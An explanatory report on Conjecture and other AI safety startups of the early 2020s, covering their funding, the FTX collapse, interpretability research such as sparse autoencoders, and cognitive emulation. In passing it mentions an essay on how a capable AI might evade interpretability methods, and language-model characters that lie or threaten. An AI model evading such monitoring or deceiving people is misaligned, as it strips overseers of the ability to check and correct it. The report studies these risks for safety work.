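# Conjecture and other AI safety startups of the early 2020s that changed course or closed

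## The new AI safety organizations of 2021 to 2023

AI safety organizations are companies and nonprofits whose stated main purpose is to reduce the risks of advanced AI, including the risk that future systems escape human control. Dozens started between 2021 and 2023. Some grew large, while others changed their purpose within a year or two, lost most of their staff or shut down. This report focuses on Conjecture, a London company that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded in 2022. Conjecture first studied how language models work internally, then worked on its own design for safer AI, and later turned to selling products. It ended in 2026, when Leahy, its chief executive, left for the campaign group ControlAI.

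### Terms, and the claim under test

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people intend it to pursue. It is hard partly because developers train modern systems on large amounts of data instead of writing out their behaviour, so nobody can tell from the code what a system will do in a new situation. Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. Reading a model's internal logic may expose behaviour that testers who see only inputs and outputs would miss, according to a US National Science Foundation funding call reproduced in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*.

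Course-setting means influencing which problems and methods a field works on, rather than adding work to an existing direction. The phrase comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on the timing of work against existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster). Ord argued that people see distant dangers poorly, so someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may find out that it was the wrong approach, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. This is a reason to leave specialised research until later. Work on changing course should come early, because a movement heading the wrong way wastes more labour the longer it takes to turn. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done now had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while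 work on growth or direction could have ten times as much. He made one large exception for early technical research that helps people work out which direction to take.

A new organization with its own research agenda would claim that exception for itself. The question is whether people who entered the field after 2020 could still set new research directions by founding organizations. By Ord's reasoning, latecomers have less time for a correction to produce benefits, but they also see the danger from closer up.

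Optimism about founders was common at the time. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, Stephen McAleese (2022) was struck by how many well-known organizations were very new, and took this as a sign that some of the most influential ones did not exist yet. That is a reasonable guess, though an organization can become well known within a year of its founding without having influenced the field.

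### How fast the field grew

McAleese listed every organization he could find, estimated the number of full-time researchers at each from staff pages, LinkedIn, author lists and direct enquiries, and added about 80 people who worked independently or in programmes outside the listed groups. His estimate for technical researchers was 277, with a range from 99 to 558. He gave founding years for 18 entries, nine of which dated from 2021 or 2022. Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center were founded in 2021, and the Center for AI Safety, the Fund for Alignment Research, Conjecture, Aligned AI, Apart Research and Encultured AI in 2022. All nine were small; the largest, Anthropic, had perhaps 15 safety researchers, and Encultured had two.

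Three years later McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, repeated the exercise. The staff figures below are full-time equivalents.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | about 300 | about 600 |
| Non-technical staff (policy, governance, advocacy) | about 100 | about 500 |
| Active technical organizations | about 20 | 67 |

In 2022 he expected the number of technical organizations to reach 40 only in 2029. The 2025 list has roughly 70 technical entries, 33 of them with a founding year between 2021 and 2023.

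Part of the increase comes from the later list's broader scope. It includes university groups and even individual researchers, some of whom had been working long before 2022, so the difference between the two counts includes more than newly founded organizations. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected in the comments that McAleese was measuring employment at organizations with an AI safety label, which leaves out many academics and Chinese groups. A commenter from Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said the count for that center was too high, because only about a quarter of the 25 people included worked on the relevant risks. Neither objection changes the direction of the trend. The shift from three technical workers for every non-technical one to nearly equal numbers probably holds as well.

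### Why people founded them then

In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write passable prose and some code. Before then, people worried about general-purpose AI had little to experiment on. McAleese expected growth to continue partly because, as existing systems come to resemble the feared ones, experiments on them become more informative and it becomes easier to believe that the feared ones are possible. Language models also made it easier for outsiders to enter the field. Conjecture's founders and early staff came mostly from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that built language models and released them for free. *Conjecture (org)* (zeshen, 2022) listed three initial research directions for the company, including new ways of reasoning about large language models and interpretability at scale.

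Funding for AI safety had also grown. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated all AI safety spending in 2017 at about $9 million, and 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, estimated that effective altruists alone spent about $40 million in 2019. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and careers, and it supplied most of the field's donors. The two estimates measure slightly different things, but that difference doesn't explain such a large rise. Venture investors took an interest because the same language models looked saleable.

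Many people wanted to work in AI safety. SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, had 460 applicants for about 60 places in summer 2023, and *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* concludes that leaders and mentors were scarcer than recruits. If so, founding an organization was one of the more useful things a capable newcomer could do.

### Grants, venture capital and revenue

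Who funds researchers affects what they can work on. A philanthropic grant gives the donor no ownership, but the donor has influence when its staff choose among proposals and when a grant comes up for renewal. The median AI safety grant was $257,000 at Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It was $100,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn mainly finances, and $25,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund. The funding overview assumes that one Conjecture employee cost about $300,000 a year, so even Open Philanthropy's median grant would not have covered one employee for a year. Open Philanthropy's average grant was much higher, at $1.67 million, because some of its grants were very large.

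Few funders give AI safety grants, so a founder with an unfashionable agenda has to persuade much the same people who finance the fashionable ones. In 2024 Open Philanthropy spent $63.6 million on AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $13.2 million and the Long-Term Future Fund $4 million, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. These funders are not fully independent of each other, since about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy.

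AI safety organizations can also raise venture capital. Investors buy shares and hope to sell them for more, so they don't have to agree with anyone about alignment, but they do need a company that could become very valuable. Depending on the terms, they may get board seats, regular accounts and a veto over some decisions, and they will eventually ask where the revenue will come from. Conjecture raised venture capital, with Sam Bankman-Fried among its backers, and Anthropic raised far more.

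Customers ask for less than donors or investors do. They want a product that works at a price they accept, and most have no opinion about the seller's research. In principle, a company that relies on customers can study what it likes, but in practice the product takes staff time first and research gets what is left. The funding overview roughly estimates that, among for-profit companies, Conjecture had between 5 and 15 of its 21 employees working on safety, and Anthropic had between 10 and 40 of its 164. It values the safety work of these two companies, OpenAI and DeepMind at about $32 million a year in total, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. These are guesses from headcounts and salaries, but they show why a company's fundraising total is a poor measure of its research budget.

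Organizations mixed the models. Open Philanthropy gave Conjecture, a for-profit company, $245,000 in 2023 towards SERI MATS.

### The collapse of FTX

Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had said for years that he meant to give his fortune away. In February 2022 the FTX Future Fund (2022) announced that it would distribute at least $100 million within the year and could in principle manage $1 billion. It invited people to start new projects and listed AI safety among its areas of interest.

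*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Over 100 outside "regrantors" had budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars, and the fund's staff usually approved their choices within 72 hours. An open call drew more than 1,700 applications, of which the fund accepted 4%. The call attracted fewer founders than the staff had hoped, so money alone was evidently not enough to produce new organizations.

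AI accounted for 76 of the 262 awards and about $20 million. By August 2022, when the fund was half a year old, its AI safety grants totaled about $32 million according to the funding overview, or less if some grants never arrived. By comparison, Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor, spent about $46 million on AI safety in all of 2023.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's leaders resigned and said they expected many grants to go unpaid. The fund had promised $160 million by 1 September, according to Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*. How much it paid is less clear. An anonymous source told Bloomberg, in *Sam Bankman-Fried's red flags were seen in all corners of his empire*, that about $90 million of the promised grants would never be paid. A month before the collapse, the FTX Foundation, the fund's parent, had said that $90 million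 had gone out through the fund, without making clear whether this included later instalments. If both figures are right, the fund had promised about $180 million and paid half, which is consistent with the September total plus some weeks of further grants.

The damage was uneven because some grants were paid in instalments. Kahn reported that the news organization ProPublica had received the first part of a $5 million grant from a related Bankman-Fried foundation, then learned that the payments due in 2023 and 2024 were on hold. An organization that had hired staff because it had been promised several years of funding was worse off than one that had never applied.

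Recipients of FTX money also could not count on keeping it. American bankruptcy law lets a failed company's administrators try to recover certain payments it made before the failure, especially those from the last 90 days. Some researchers tried to return their grants before a court could order it, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023). The British and American arms of the charity Effective Ventures paid back $26,786,503 in a settlement, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to the charity's *EV updates*. In October 2023 FTX's new managers went to court for information about $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety, as PYMNTS reported in *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit*. The deadline for new claims against grantees did not pass until November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations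 has expired*.

FTX had also bought shares in Anthropic, which its administrators sold in 2024 for more than $880 million, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic did not have to return the investment. FTX held no shares in its grantees, so the administrators could only ask them to return the grants.

### Pivot, shrinkage, fading and closure

People say an organization "didn't work out" to describe any of four very different outcomes, each of which needs its own evidence.

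A pivot is a change in an organization's main research agenda, product or purpose while the organization continues. The evidence for a pivot is a dated announcement or, without one, a clear change in what the staff publish and sell. Lists of organizations record pivots poorly. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field, a closing year of 2024 in its technical table. Its non-technical table lists the institute again, with a founding year of 2024 and five people in advocacy. The institute changed its work but never closed, so a count of rows would wrongly include one closure and one new organization. Conjecture has ten people in both the 2022 and the 2025 list, although its research programme changed completely in between.

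An organization has shrunk if it has fewer staff or less money but the same purpose. Showing this requires two counts made in the same way, ideally from accounts or tax returns, because informal counts can easily mislead. McAleese's 2022 post listed 25 researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in one table and 30 in another. He counted 10 in 2025, which would be a steep drop, but a researcher at the centre put that year's figure at about 18.

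Fading is the loss of most staff, output or activity without an announced closure. It is the hardest of the four to prove because the evidence is an absence of activity, such as no new papers, an empty staff page or a lapsed website. Any one of these signs is weak evidence, since a team may be quiet because it is working on a long project or has stopped publishing on principle. Encultured AI is in McAleese's 2022 list but not the 2025 one, which is a reason to investigate but does not establish what happened. He found organizations through web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites, a procedure that will tend to miss those that faded. Only three of his technical entries have a closing year, and that count is weak evidence of how many organizations ended.

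Closure is the easiest outcome to establish, either from a dated statement by the organization or its host, or from an official record that the legal entity has dissolved. The dissolution date may be misleading, since a company can stop its research years before it is formally dissolved.

None of the four shows by itself that the research failed. A group that lost an FTX grant in November 2022 and closed the next spring did so because a cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. Groups can also close because founders leave or larger laboratories hire their staff. Survival doesn't show that the research succeeded either, since a company can last for years on a product unrelated to its original idea. Judging the research requires checking whether the method worked when other people tried it, whether anyone built on it, and whether the original researchers gave it up and why. The closure of the Future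 of Humanity Institute in 2024, for example, did not change the merits of Ord's argument about course-setting.

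## What Conjecture first set out to research, and what came of it

Conjecture's founders expected human-level AI to arrive soon and to come from neural networks much like the existing ones, only larger. A safety method would therefore have to work on very large language models. When it launched in April 2022, Conjecture (2022) announced research in three areas. It wanted a better way of thinking about what a language model is, and interpretability methods that would still work on models with many billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It also planned to study the history and philosophy of alignment by comparing existing approaches, reviving ideas researchers had dropped too early and proposing new ones.

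Conjecture acknowledged that its interpretability plans were close to work already under way at Anthropic. Chris Olah, who led that work, was known for reconstructing small pieces of a network by hand. Conjecture wanted methods that needed less manual work, such as training one language model to label the parts of another.

### Superposition: three features in two dimensions

A neuron in an artificial network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on a number called its activation. Many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of thing, which makes networks much harder to interpret. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) showed one in an image classifier that responded to dog noses and metal poles. Another, in the language model GPT-2, responded to commas in lists and to adjectives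 such as "small" and "tired".

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, studied superposition in very small networks.

The smallest interesting case has two neurons and three features. Suppose the features are that a text is in French, that it contains computer code and that it is about sport. The activations of two neurons are the coordinates of a point in a plane, so the network can give the features three directions at 120 degrees to each other:

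French = (1, 0), code = (−½, √3/2), sport = (−½, −√3/2)

If a text is in French and has neither of the other features, the activations are (1, 0). A later layer recovers the features by multiplying the activations by each feature's direction and adding the products, which gives 1 for French and −½ for each of the others. Most networks then apply a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is 1, 0, 0, which correctly shows that only the French feature is present.

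A French text with code in it gives the activations (½, √3/2), from which the later layer computes ½, ½, 0, the right features at half strength. If all three features are present, their directions cancel out, the activations are (0, 0) and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works well when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once, and most properties of a text are rare enough for that.

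The arrangement lets the network use fewer neurons but makes it harder to interpret. The first neuron is polysemantic because its activation changes with all three features. Standard methods that find at most two directions in a two-dimensional space cannot recover all three features.

### The polytope lens

Black and colleagues, who included all three of Conjecture's founders, doubted that directions were the right unit of description either. In a purely linear network, doubling the activity in one layer would not change what it meant. But when they scaled up the activity that a photograph of a cougar produced in an image classifier, keeping its direction the same, the classifier's answer changed to cheetah. A direction evidently keeps its meaning only within some range of strengths, and the theory that features are directions doesn't specify that range.

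Their alternative starts from the fact that a ReLU neuron is either on or off. The inputs at which it switches form a flat boundary that divides the space of possible inputs in two. Two neurons in the same layer can divide it into four regions, and the number of regions grows exponentially as neurons are added. These regions are polytopes, the many-dimensional counterparts of polygons. No neuron switches inside a polytope, so the whole network there multiplies the input by one matrix and adds a constant, and a direction keeps the same meaning throughout. A string of ones and zeros identifies each polytope by recording which neurons are on. Neighbouring polytopes differ in one digit, so the number of differing digits roughly measures how differently the network treats two inputs.

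Black and colleagues tested three predictions, including that small regions would have a single meaning even where single neurons did not. When they grouped similar activity in the image classifier and in GPT-2, most groups did have one meaning, such as a type of animal or strings of DNA letters. Grouping by the on-off strings alone also worked. This is weak support for polytopes because, as the researchers pointed out, any method that groups sufficiently similar activity should give such results. Most directions they extracted from GPT-2 with a standard statistical method also had one meaning, which fits the older view just as well.

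They also expected to find more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. After adjusting for distance, they found this only in a trained network, and the difference was small, though it grew in later layers. Finally, they expected a classifier's answer to change where boundaries were dense, but the results were mixed. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the normal activity and zero, but the answer often changed when activity was much stronger than normal, where boundaries were sparse.

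The researchers were unsure whether describing a network by its polytopes was worth the complexity. The description is exact for ReLU networks, but a network has far too many polytopes to list, and nobody knew how to break the description into parts a person could understand separately.

### "Simulators"

Conjecture's best-known work on how to think about language models was "Simulators", an essay that a researcher writing as janus published in September 2022. A GPT-type model learns to continue a text plausibly, whereas much of the older literature on AI risk imagined an agent that acts to achieve its goals. If the text is a dialogue between a doctor and a patient, the model writes both parts and has no more reason to side with one than the other.

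On this view the model is a simulator, and the doctor and the patient are simulacra, characters that exist only while they are part of the text. A simulacrum can have goals, lie or make threats without the simulator having any goals of its own. For safety research, this means one alarming or reassuring answer is evidence about the character the prompt evoked, and only indirectly about the model. It also raises the question of which characters a model can simulate, and whether some would be dangerous if the model were capable enough.

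The essay was popular, and Conjecture's leaders thought it had improved many readers' intuitions. Researchers with long experience of such models told them it did not help. This often happens with conceptual frames, because people who have worked out something similar for themselves gain little from a name for it. The work had also taken months and produced only one main output, and the frame did not come with an experiment that could prove it wrong.

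### Philosophy of alignment and the Refine incubator

Adam Shimi led the work on history and philosophy, which the company called epistemology. His team wrote about why alignment is hard to study and argued that the field needs many different approaches. In 2022 Shimi ran an incubator called Refine to produce them. Most training programmes teach newcomers to extend an established agenda, but Refine was meant to create independent researchers with radically different agendas of their own. It was Conjecture's most direct test of whether newcomers can set new directions.

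Shimi (2022), in *What I Learned Running Refine*, scored the result zero out of five. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from existing approaches. One was still developing an agenda, one had found a neglected opportunity in building up the field, and one felt they needed to learn more before working on alignment directly. All five said they would highly recommend the programme, and together they published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, the field's main discussion site.

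Shimi mostly blamed the way he had run it. He had advertised on websites and chat servers for effective altruists and rationalists, an overlapping community interested in reasoning and AI risk, so he was unlikely to recruit a linguist or a sociologist. Each participant was weak in at least one of the traits needed for independent research, such as tolerance for its emotional and material difficulties. The sessions covered too many of Shimi's own ideas and too little of the state of the art.

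Shimi also came to doubt the goal of training other people to find new directions, because it left the hard question of what needed doing to the next generation. He thought this could be right for a problem with decades to run, where growth has time to compound, but he expected much less time and had his own ideas to pursue.

None of Refine's five participants produced a radically new agenda, but that result is not as bad as it sounds. Even if one participant in ten would eventually produce one, a group of five would contain no such person 59% of the time. One later commenter thought Shimi's measure too harsh for this reason, since even a well-run programme would mostly produce variations on existing ideas. Shimi ran Refine only once. It gives some evidence that radically new agendas are rare among people from the usual community, but almost none about outsiders, because it did not recruit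 any.

### Withholding risky findings

Conjecture worried about infohazards, meaning true information that can do harm if it spreads. It was mainly concerned about information that would help others build human-level AI sooner. Alignment researchers can discover this kind of information by accident, because understanding why a model works well may also help them see how to improve it.

Under Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, staff marked every project as secret, private or public. They could share secret projects only with selected individuals and private ones only with selected groups. These limits also applied within the company. An employee on a secret project could tell colleagues only that it was secret, according to Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy*. Staff could share nothing outside the company without an internal review.

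Conjecture's leaders published the policy so that outsiders could hold them to it and other organizations could copy it. Its success depended on this, because a small company adds little safety by keeping quiet if larger laboratories keep publishing. Many people praised the policy, but by November 2022 no other organization had publicly made a similar commitment, and Conjecture knew of only one that had done so privately.

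### The company's verdict after eight months

On 23 November 2022 the company's leaders published an unusually blunt assessment of their own work, *Conjecture: a retrospective after 8 months of work* (Leahy, Black and colleagues, 2022). They wrote that most of their efforts had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". They called the practical use of polytopes negligible so far, because the research had not enabled anyone to do anything new with a network. They also criticised an essay on how a capable AI might evade interpretability methods for discussing a problem without offering a technique. In their view, the philosophical work had mostly described the difficulty of alignment, and Refine had done more for its participants' education than for research.

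They were happier with the company's engineering. They considered its software for running and studying language models, built by a small team, comparable to the systems of many large industrial laboratories. They also called their administrative and financial support for training programmes in London, including SERI MATS, a bright spot, though neither this nor the software counted as progress on alignment by itself.

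Conjecture thought part of the problem was that it had worked too slowly. It had spent months polishing papers, partly to avoid embarrassment and partly to impress funders, and senior staff had spent time on fundraising that they could have spent on research. It planned to work in shorter cycles and publish rougher results. The interpretability team had already changed how it worked and had learned more in two months than in the previous six.

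Conjecture judged its research by whether it plainly worked against a problem that nobody had solved. Almost every other group in the field had also failed by that standard, so the retrospective is better evidence of Conjecture's ambition than of how it compared with its peers.

Outsiders were kinder, though they had reservations. Ben Pace, who helped run the Alignment Forum, told the founders he had thought it 87% likely that they would be less competent at alignment than they turned out to be. He found the withholding policy and janus's essays thoughtful, though he disagreed with parts of them. He worried that the company's plan to sell products might be "the beginning of the end", since becoming profitable could take its attention away from alignment for three to five years. He also thought that Conjecture, in trying to bring laboratories together, put friendliness ahead of frank criticism.

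Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who later led Google DeepMind's team, disagreed with Pace about frankness. He argued that complete frankness can end cooperation between people who think each other's work dangerous, and that some people need to keep that cooperation going. He agreed with the founders that their work had not reached the core of alignment. He was most enthusiastic about the plan to publish faster, because interpretability was full of small, day-long experiments that nobody wrote up. He added that researchers outside universities were freer to share them because their careers depended less on being first.

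### Reading a weight matrix

Two interpretability results soon followed in the new style. For one of them, Beren Millidge and Sid Black examined a language model's weights, the tables of numbers (matrices) by which each layer multiplies its input. They used singular value decomposition, a standard technique that rewrites any matrix M as a sum of simple pieces:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how much of the input lies along one direction, v, multiplies that amount by a number, σ, and writes the result along another direction, u. The pieces with the largest σ have the largest effect. Millidge and Black passed the directions from GPT-2's matrices through the table that the model uses to turn its internal state into words. This gave them a list of the words most closely tied to each direction.

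Many lists had an obvious theme, such as politics or online business. In the later layers of a mid-sized GPT-2, the researchers judged 70% to 80% of the top 50 directions interpretable. Random matrices gave lists with no theme, so the themes did not come from the procedure. Deleting a direction from the model mostly affected words related to that direction's theme.

Labelling 960 directions by hand took about six hours, so Millidge and Black also had GPT-3 propose a theme for each direction's list and then check its own proposals. The founders had planned something close to this in April. What counted as a theme was partly subjective, and the two sets of labels showed different trends in interpretability from the strongest directions to the weakest. Millidge and Black considered this a major inconsistency.

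The decomposition also never returns more directions than the matrix has dimensions, and those directions are always at right angles to each other. In the two-neuron example, it would return two directions and could not recover three features 120 degrees apart. One reader pointed out this mathematical limit in the comments and suggested sparse coding, a family of methods from the 1990s that can find more directions than there are dimensions.

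### The sparse autoencoder report

In mid-December 2022, about three weeks after the retrospective, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, tried one of the simplest sparse coding methods. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that receives another network's activity and learns to reproduce it from a few active features out of a large set. Let x be the activity, a list of h numbers. The autoencoder first computes a longer list c, with J numbers, and then uses c to rebuild x:

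c = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dc

Training sets W, b and D. The columns of D are J directions, all of length 1, and each is a candidate feature. The numbers in c are the strengths of these candidates, so the rebuilt activity x̂ is a weighted sum of the candidates that are switched on. Training minimizes this loss:

L = (1/h) ‖x − Dc‖² + (α/J) Σ|cⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the active candidates, which pushes most of them to zero, and α sets the penalty's weight. In the two-neuron example, an autoencoder with the three correct directions in D would rebuild the French text's activity from one active candidate.

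Many sets of directions can rebuild the same activity, so the autoencoder can have a low loss without having found the features that the network uses. The researchers therefore began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They chose 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and generated activity by adding up about five of them at a time, at varying strengths. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. To score the autoencoder, they found the learned direction closest to each true feature, took the cosine of the angle between them (1 means the same direction) and averaged over all 512 features.

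The autoencoder recovered the true features almost completely. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought it might rebuild the data well from the wrong directions. It worked with α between about 0.03 and 0.3, and with one to eight times as many candidate features as true ones.

Then they applied it to a small language model with six layers and 31 million parameters. Nobody knew the model's true features, so they needed indirect signs of success. On the artificial data, some candidate features permanently stopped activating when the autoencoder had more than it needed, and large enough autoencoders of different sizes found similar features. But on the language model, no candidates permanently stopped activating even when the autoencoder had 102,400 of them, and the similarity score between different sizes never rose above about 0.4. The researchers therefore could not tell whether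 they had found real features.

If the silent-candidate test was right, a model with a 256-dimensional internal state held over 100,000 features. The researchers called this evidence very weak, but they worried that extracting that many features from a large model might cost more than training it. Sharkey later regretted giving a figure, since readers took it more seriously than he had intended. He strongly suspected that the autoencoders had been trained too little. A brief follow-up in April 2023 supported this suspicion, as results from a much smaller model looked far more like those from the artificial data.

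The loss also had a flaw, because the penalty that switches off unneeded candidates makes the needed ones too weak. Suppose a single feature has a true strength of 2, and the loss is the squared error plus the estimated strength. For an estimate s, the loss is (2 − s)² + s, which is smallest at s = 1.5.

### Who started the boom

Two teams developed the method much further in 2023. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found that the features scored higher for interpretability on an automated test than directions from other methods. Sharkey supervised that project. In October 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published a detailed study of a one-layer language model. They trained on 8 billion samples of activity, over 500 times as many as the Conjecture group had used for a layer, and found features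 that people could mostly understand. Dozens of studies followed. In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, but estimated that finding all the features this way would take far more computing than training the model had. By then Goodfire was describing sparse autoencoders, in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, as the most successful tools of their kind.

At the start of 2026 Millidge wrote that he had helped start this boom. The Conjecture report came nine months before the 2023 papers, and later researchers credit it. Goodfire, an interpretability company, lists it first among its sources on sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) cites it beside the two 2023 papers and the Anthropic paper on superposition. People also built directly on the report, which is stronger evidence of its influence than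 citations are, since researchers often cite the earliest example of a method without having learned it there. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, from June 2023, repeated the artificial-data experiment with new public code, because Conjecture's was proprietary, and mentioned that Bricken had done the same at Anthropic.

However, an Anthropic researcher replied to the December report that his team had recently been working on very similar things, also with autoencoders. The team had not tried Conjecture's ways of choosing the number of candidates and, like Conjecture, had yet to get clear results on real data. In its 2023 paper, Anthropic described the outside work as independent. Anthropic had also posed the problem, and Sharkey, Braun and Millidge presented their work as an answer to its paper on superposition.

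Sharkey estimated that the report had brought progress forward by between 0.1 and 4 months. He had reason to be generous to his own work, so four months is probably near the upper limit. He also credited Conjecture's policy of publishing quick, rough results, which had let two teams explore the method in parallel. Millidge's word "helped" is accurate, because the three authors sped up a line of research that Anthropic had started and would have pursued anyway. The report was still Conjecture's most influential research, and it came just after the company's leaders had written that they had found no new method for making networks more interpretable. By June 2023 all three authors had left the company, which had moved on to cognitive emulation, its proposal for building AI from limited, human-like reasoning steps.

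### Sparse autoencoders after the boom

In the same review, Sharkey expected sparse autoencoders to remain central to interpretability but listed several problems. The features they found were probably too fine-grained and might not be the ones that matter in the network's computation. A list of features also left out how they interact to produce an answer.

Researchers found further reasons for doubt in 2025. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* reported that the usual quality scores were about as good for networks with random weights as for trained ones. A random network has learned nothing, so a good score cannot by itself show that an autoencoder has found something the network learned. In March, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave the method lower priority after finding that simple classifiers using a model's internal activity directly detected harmful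 requests better than classifiers using autoencoder features.

Fewer researchers have taken up the singular value approach. *Beyond Components*, from 2025, used singular directions to separate computations that share one part of a language model. In 2026, *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* proposed singular value decomposition as a less compute-intensive alternative to sparse autoencoders, since it requires no training and works on the model's weights.

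Anthropic's interpretability team has since shifted its focus from explaining neural networks completely to safety work that could pay off within 18 months, as Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). A complete account of how a model works had proved hard to reach, but translating a model's internal activity into text was proving workable. Anthropic bases some of its production monitors on such translation tools, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

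## Cognitive emulation, Conjecture's second research programme

Conjecture's leaders had started looking for a different approach several months before the sparse autoencoder report. In *2 Years*, Leahy (2024) dated the first ideas to late summer 2022 and said they became clearer around the end of that year. He and Alfour set them out in *Cognitive Emulation* on 25 February 2023. The company spent another year on the open technical questions. In February 2024, when Conjecture had 20 staff, Leahy announced that it was "all in" on cognitive emulation (CoEm).

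Conjecture would no longer try to explain networks after someone had trained them. It would build systems that people could understand from the start.

### Why interpretability seemed insufficient

Leahy gave his reasons in a talk at MIT in March 2023. Leahy (2023), in *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety*, summarised it as one technical obstacle and one political obstacle. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI with the full range of human abilities.)

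The technical obstacle is that an AGI would act on its surroundings, learn as it went along and do much of its thinking outside its own network. For example, if an AI agent writes notes to itself in a file and reads them the next morning, someone who understood every weight in its network still could not predict what it would do, because its actions also depend on the notes. A full explanation would need a model of the agent's environment and of how the agent learns.

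The political obstacle is that most interpretability results would make AI more capable without making it better supervised. Companies gain from insights that improve their models but have much less reason to accept monitoring. Leahy called the work of Olah's team at Anthropic brilliant but extremely early. He thought that, for the time being, it did more to make AI companies look safe than to reduce the danger.

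The technical argument is sound but limited, because interpretability can be useful without explaining everything. A test that detects when a model is lying would help even if nobody could predict the model's next action. The political prediction has held up less well, at least at Anthropic, where some production monitors are now built on interpretability tools.

Cognitive emulation turned the technical obstacle into a design principle. If a capable system will do much of its thinking outside the network anyway, its designers can make it do so in a form people can read.

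### What the proposal asked for

Leahy and Alfour used the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing why. By this definition, most modern machine learning and much of human intuition are Magic. AI companies usually gained new capabilities by adding more Magic. They trained a larger network and then found out what it could do. Users were still discovering new abilities in GPT-3 long after its release. Conjecture wanted to use as little Magic as possible and to keep track of where it was. Leahy and Alfour compared this to Rust, a programming language that prevents certain memory errors by default and has a special keyword for code where that guarantee does not hold.

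The rest of the system would imitate human reasoning. It should be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". A reasoning step could run on a neural network or on ordinary code, as long as it gave the results a human reasoner would and had no hidden side effects. Conjecture wanted people to trust a system because they understood it. This differs from an older idea, which is to scan a person's brain and run a copy of it, called an "em" by the economist Robin Hanson. People might trust an em because they trusted the original person, but its workings would be as hard to follow as a brain's.

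Leahy and Alfour chose human reasoning because people have long experience of how other people fail, and because laws and institutions assume roughly human abilities. They did not think humans were especially safe. They also suggested a test for whether a developer had built a CoEm system. CoEm systems should be able to replace the people in any arrangement without drastically changing the outcome.

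Leahy and Alfour also hoped to copy people's ability to work towards almost any goal. Speedrunners put enormous effort into finishing a video game slightly faster, and employees do all kinds of work for pay. They thought designers could keep this flexibility and leave out most human emotions and desires.

They claimed no credit for the individual ideas, and named Olah and the research organization Ought among those who had proposed similar ones. They also gave very few technical details, because they did not want to help companies racing to build more powerful AI.

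### From a task to a trace

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) described libraries of "macros", small procedures that use language models sparingly and only for specific, predictable jobs. In February 2024 Leahy said that the company was using fine-tuning, synthetic data and scaffolding to make the basic steps reliable.

Designers begin by breaking a task into simple steps, as a manager might for a new employee. To check an invoice before a company pays it, for example, someone has to find its order number and amount, look up the order and compare the amounts. If they differ, someone has to read the emails with the supplier to see whether anyone agreed to the change.

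The designers then build each step separately. Ordinary code can look up an order and compare two numbers. Reading an invoice may require a language model, but a small one may be enough if the designers fine-tune it, or train it further on examples of this one job. If they have too few real examples, they can generate synthetic data, such as thousands of artificial invoices with known order numbers. They can also measure how often this step fails and improve it before connecting it to anything else.

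Scaffolding is the ordinary code that passes the output of one step to the next. It can also keep a trace, a record of each step's input and output. If the company pays too much, an auditor can read the trace and find that the model misread $1,800 as $18,000. If the company had instead given GPT-4 all the documents and asked whether to pay, it would have an answer but no dependable record of how the model reached it.

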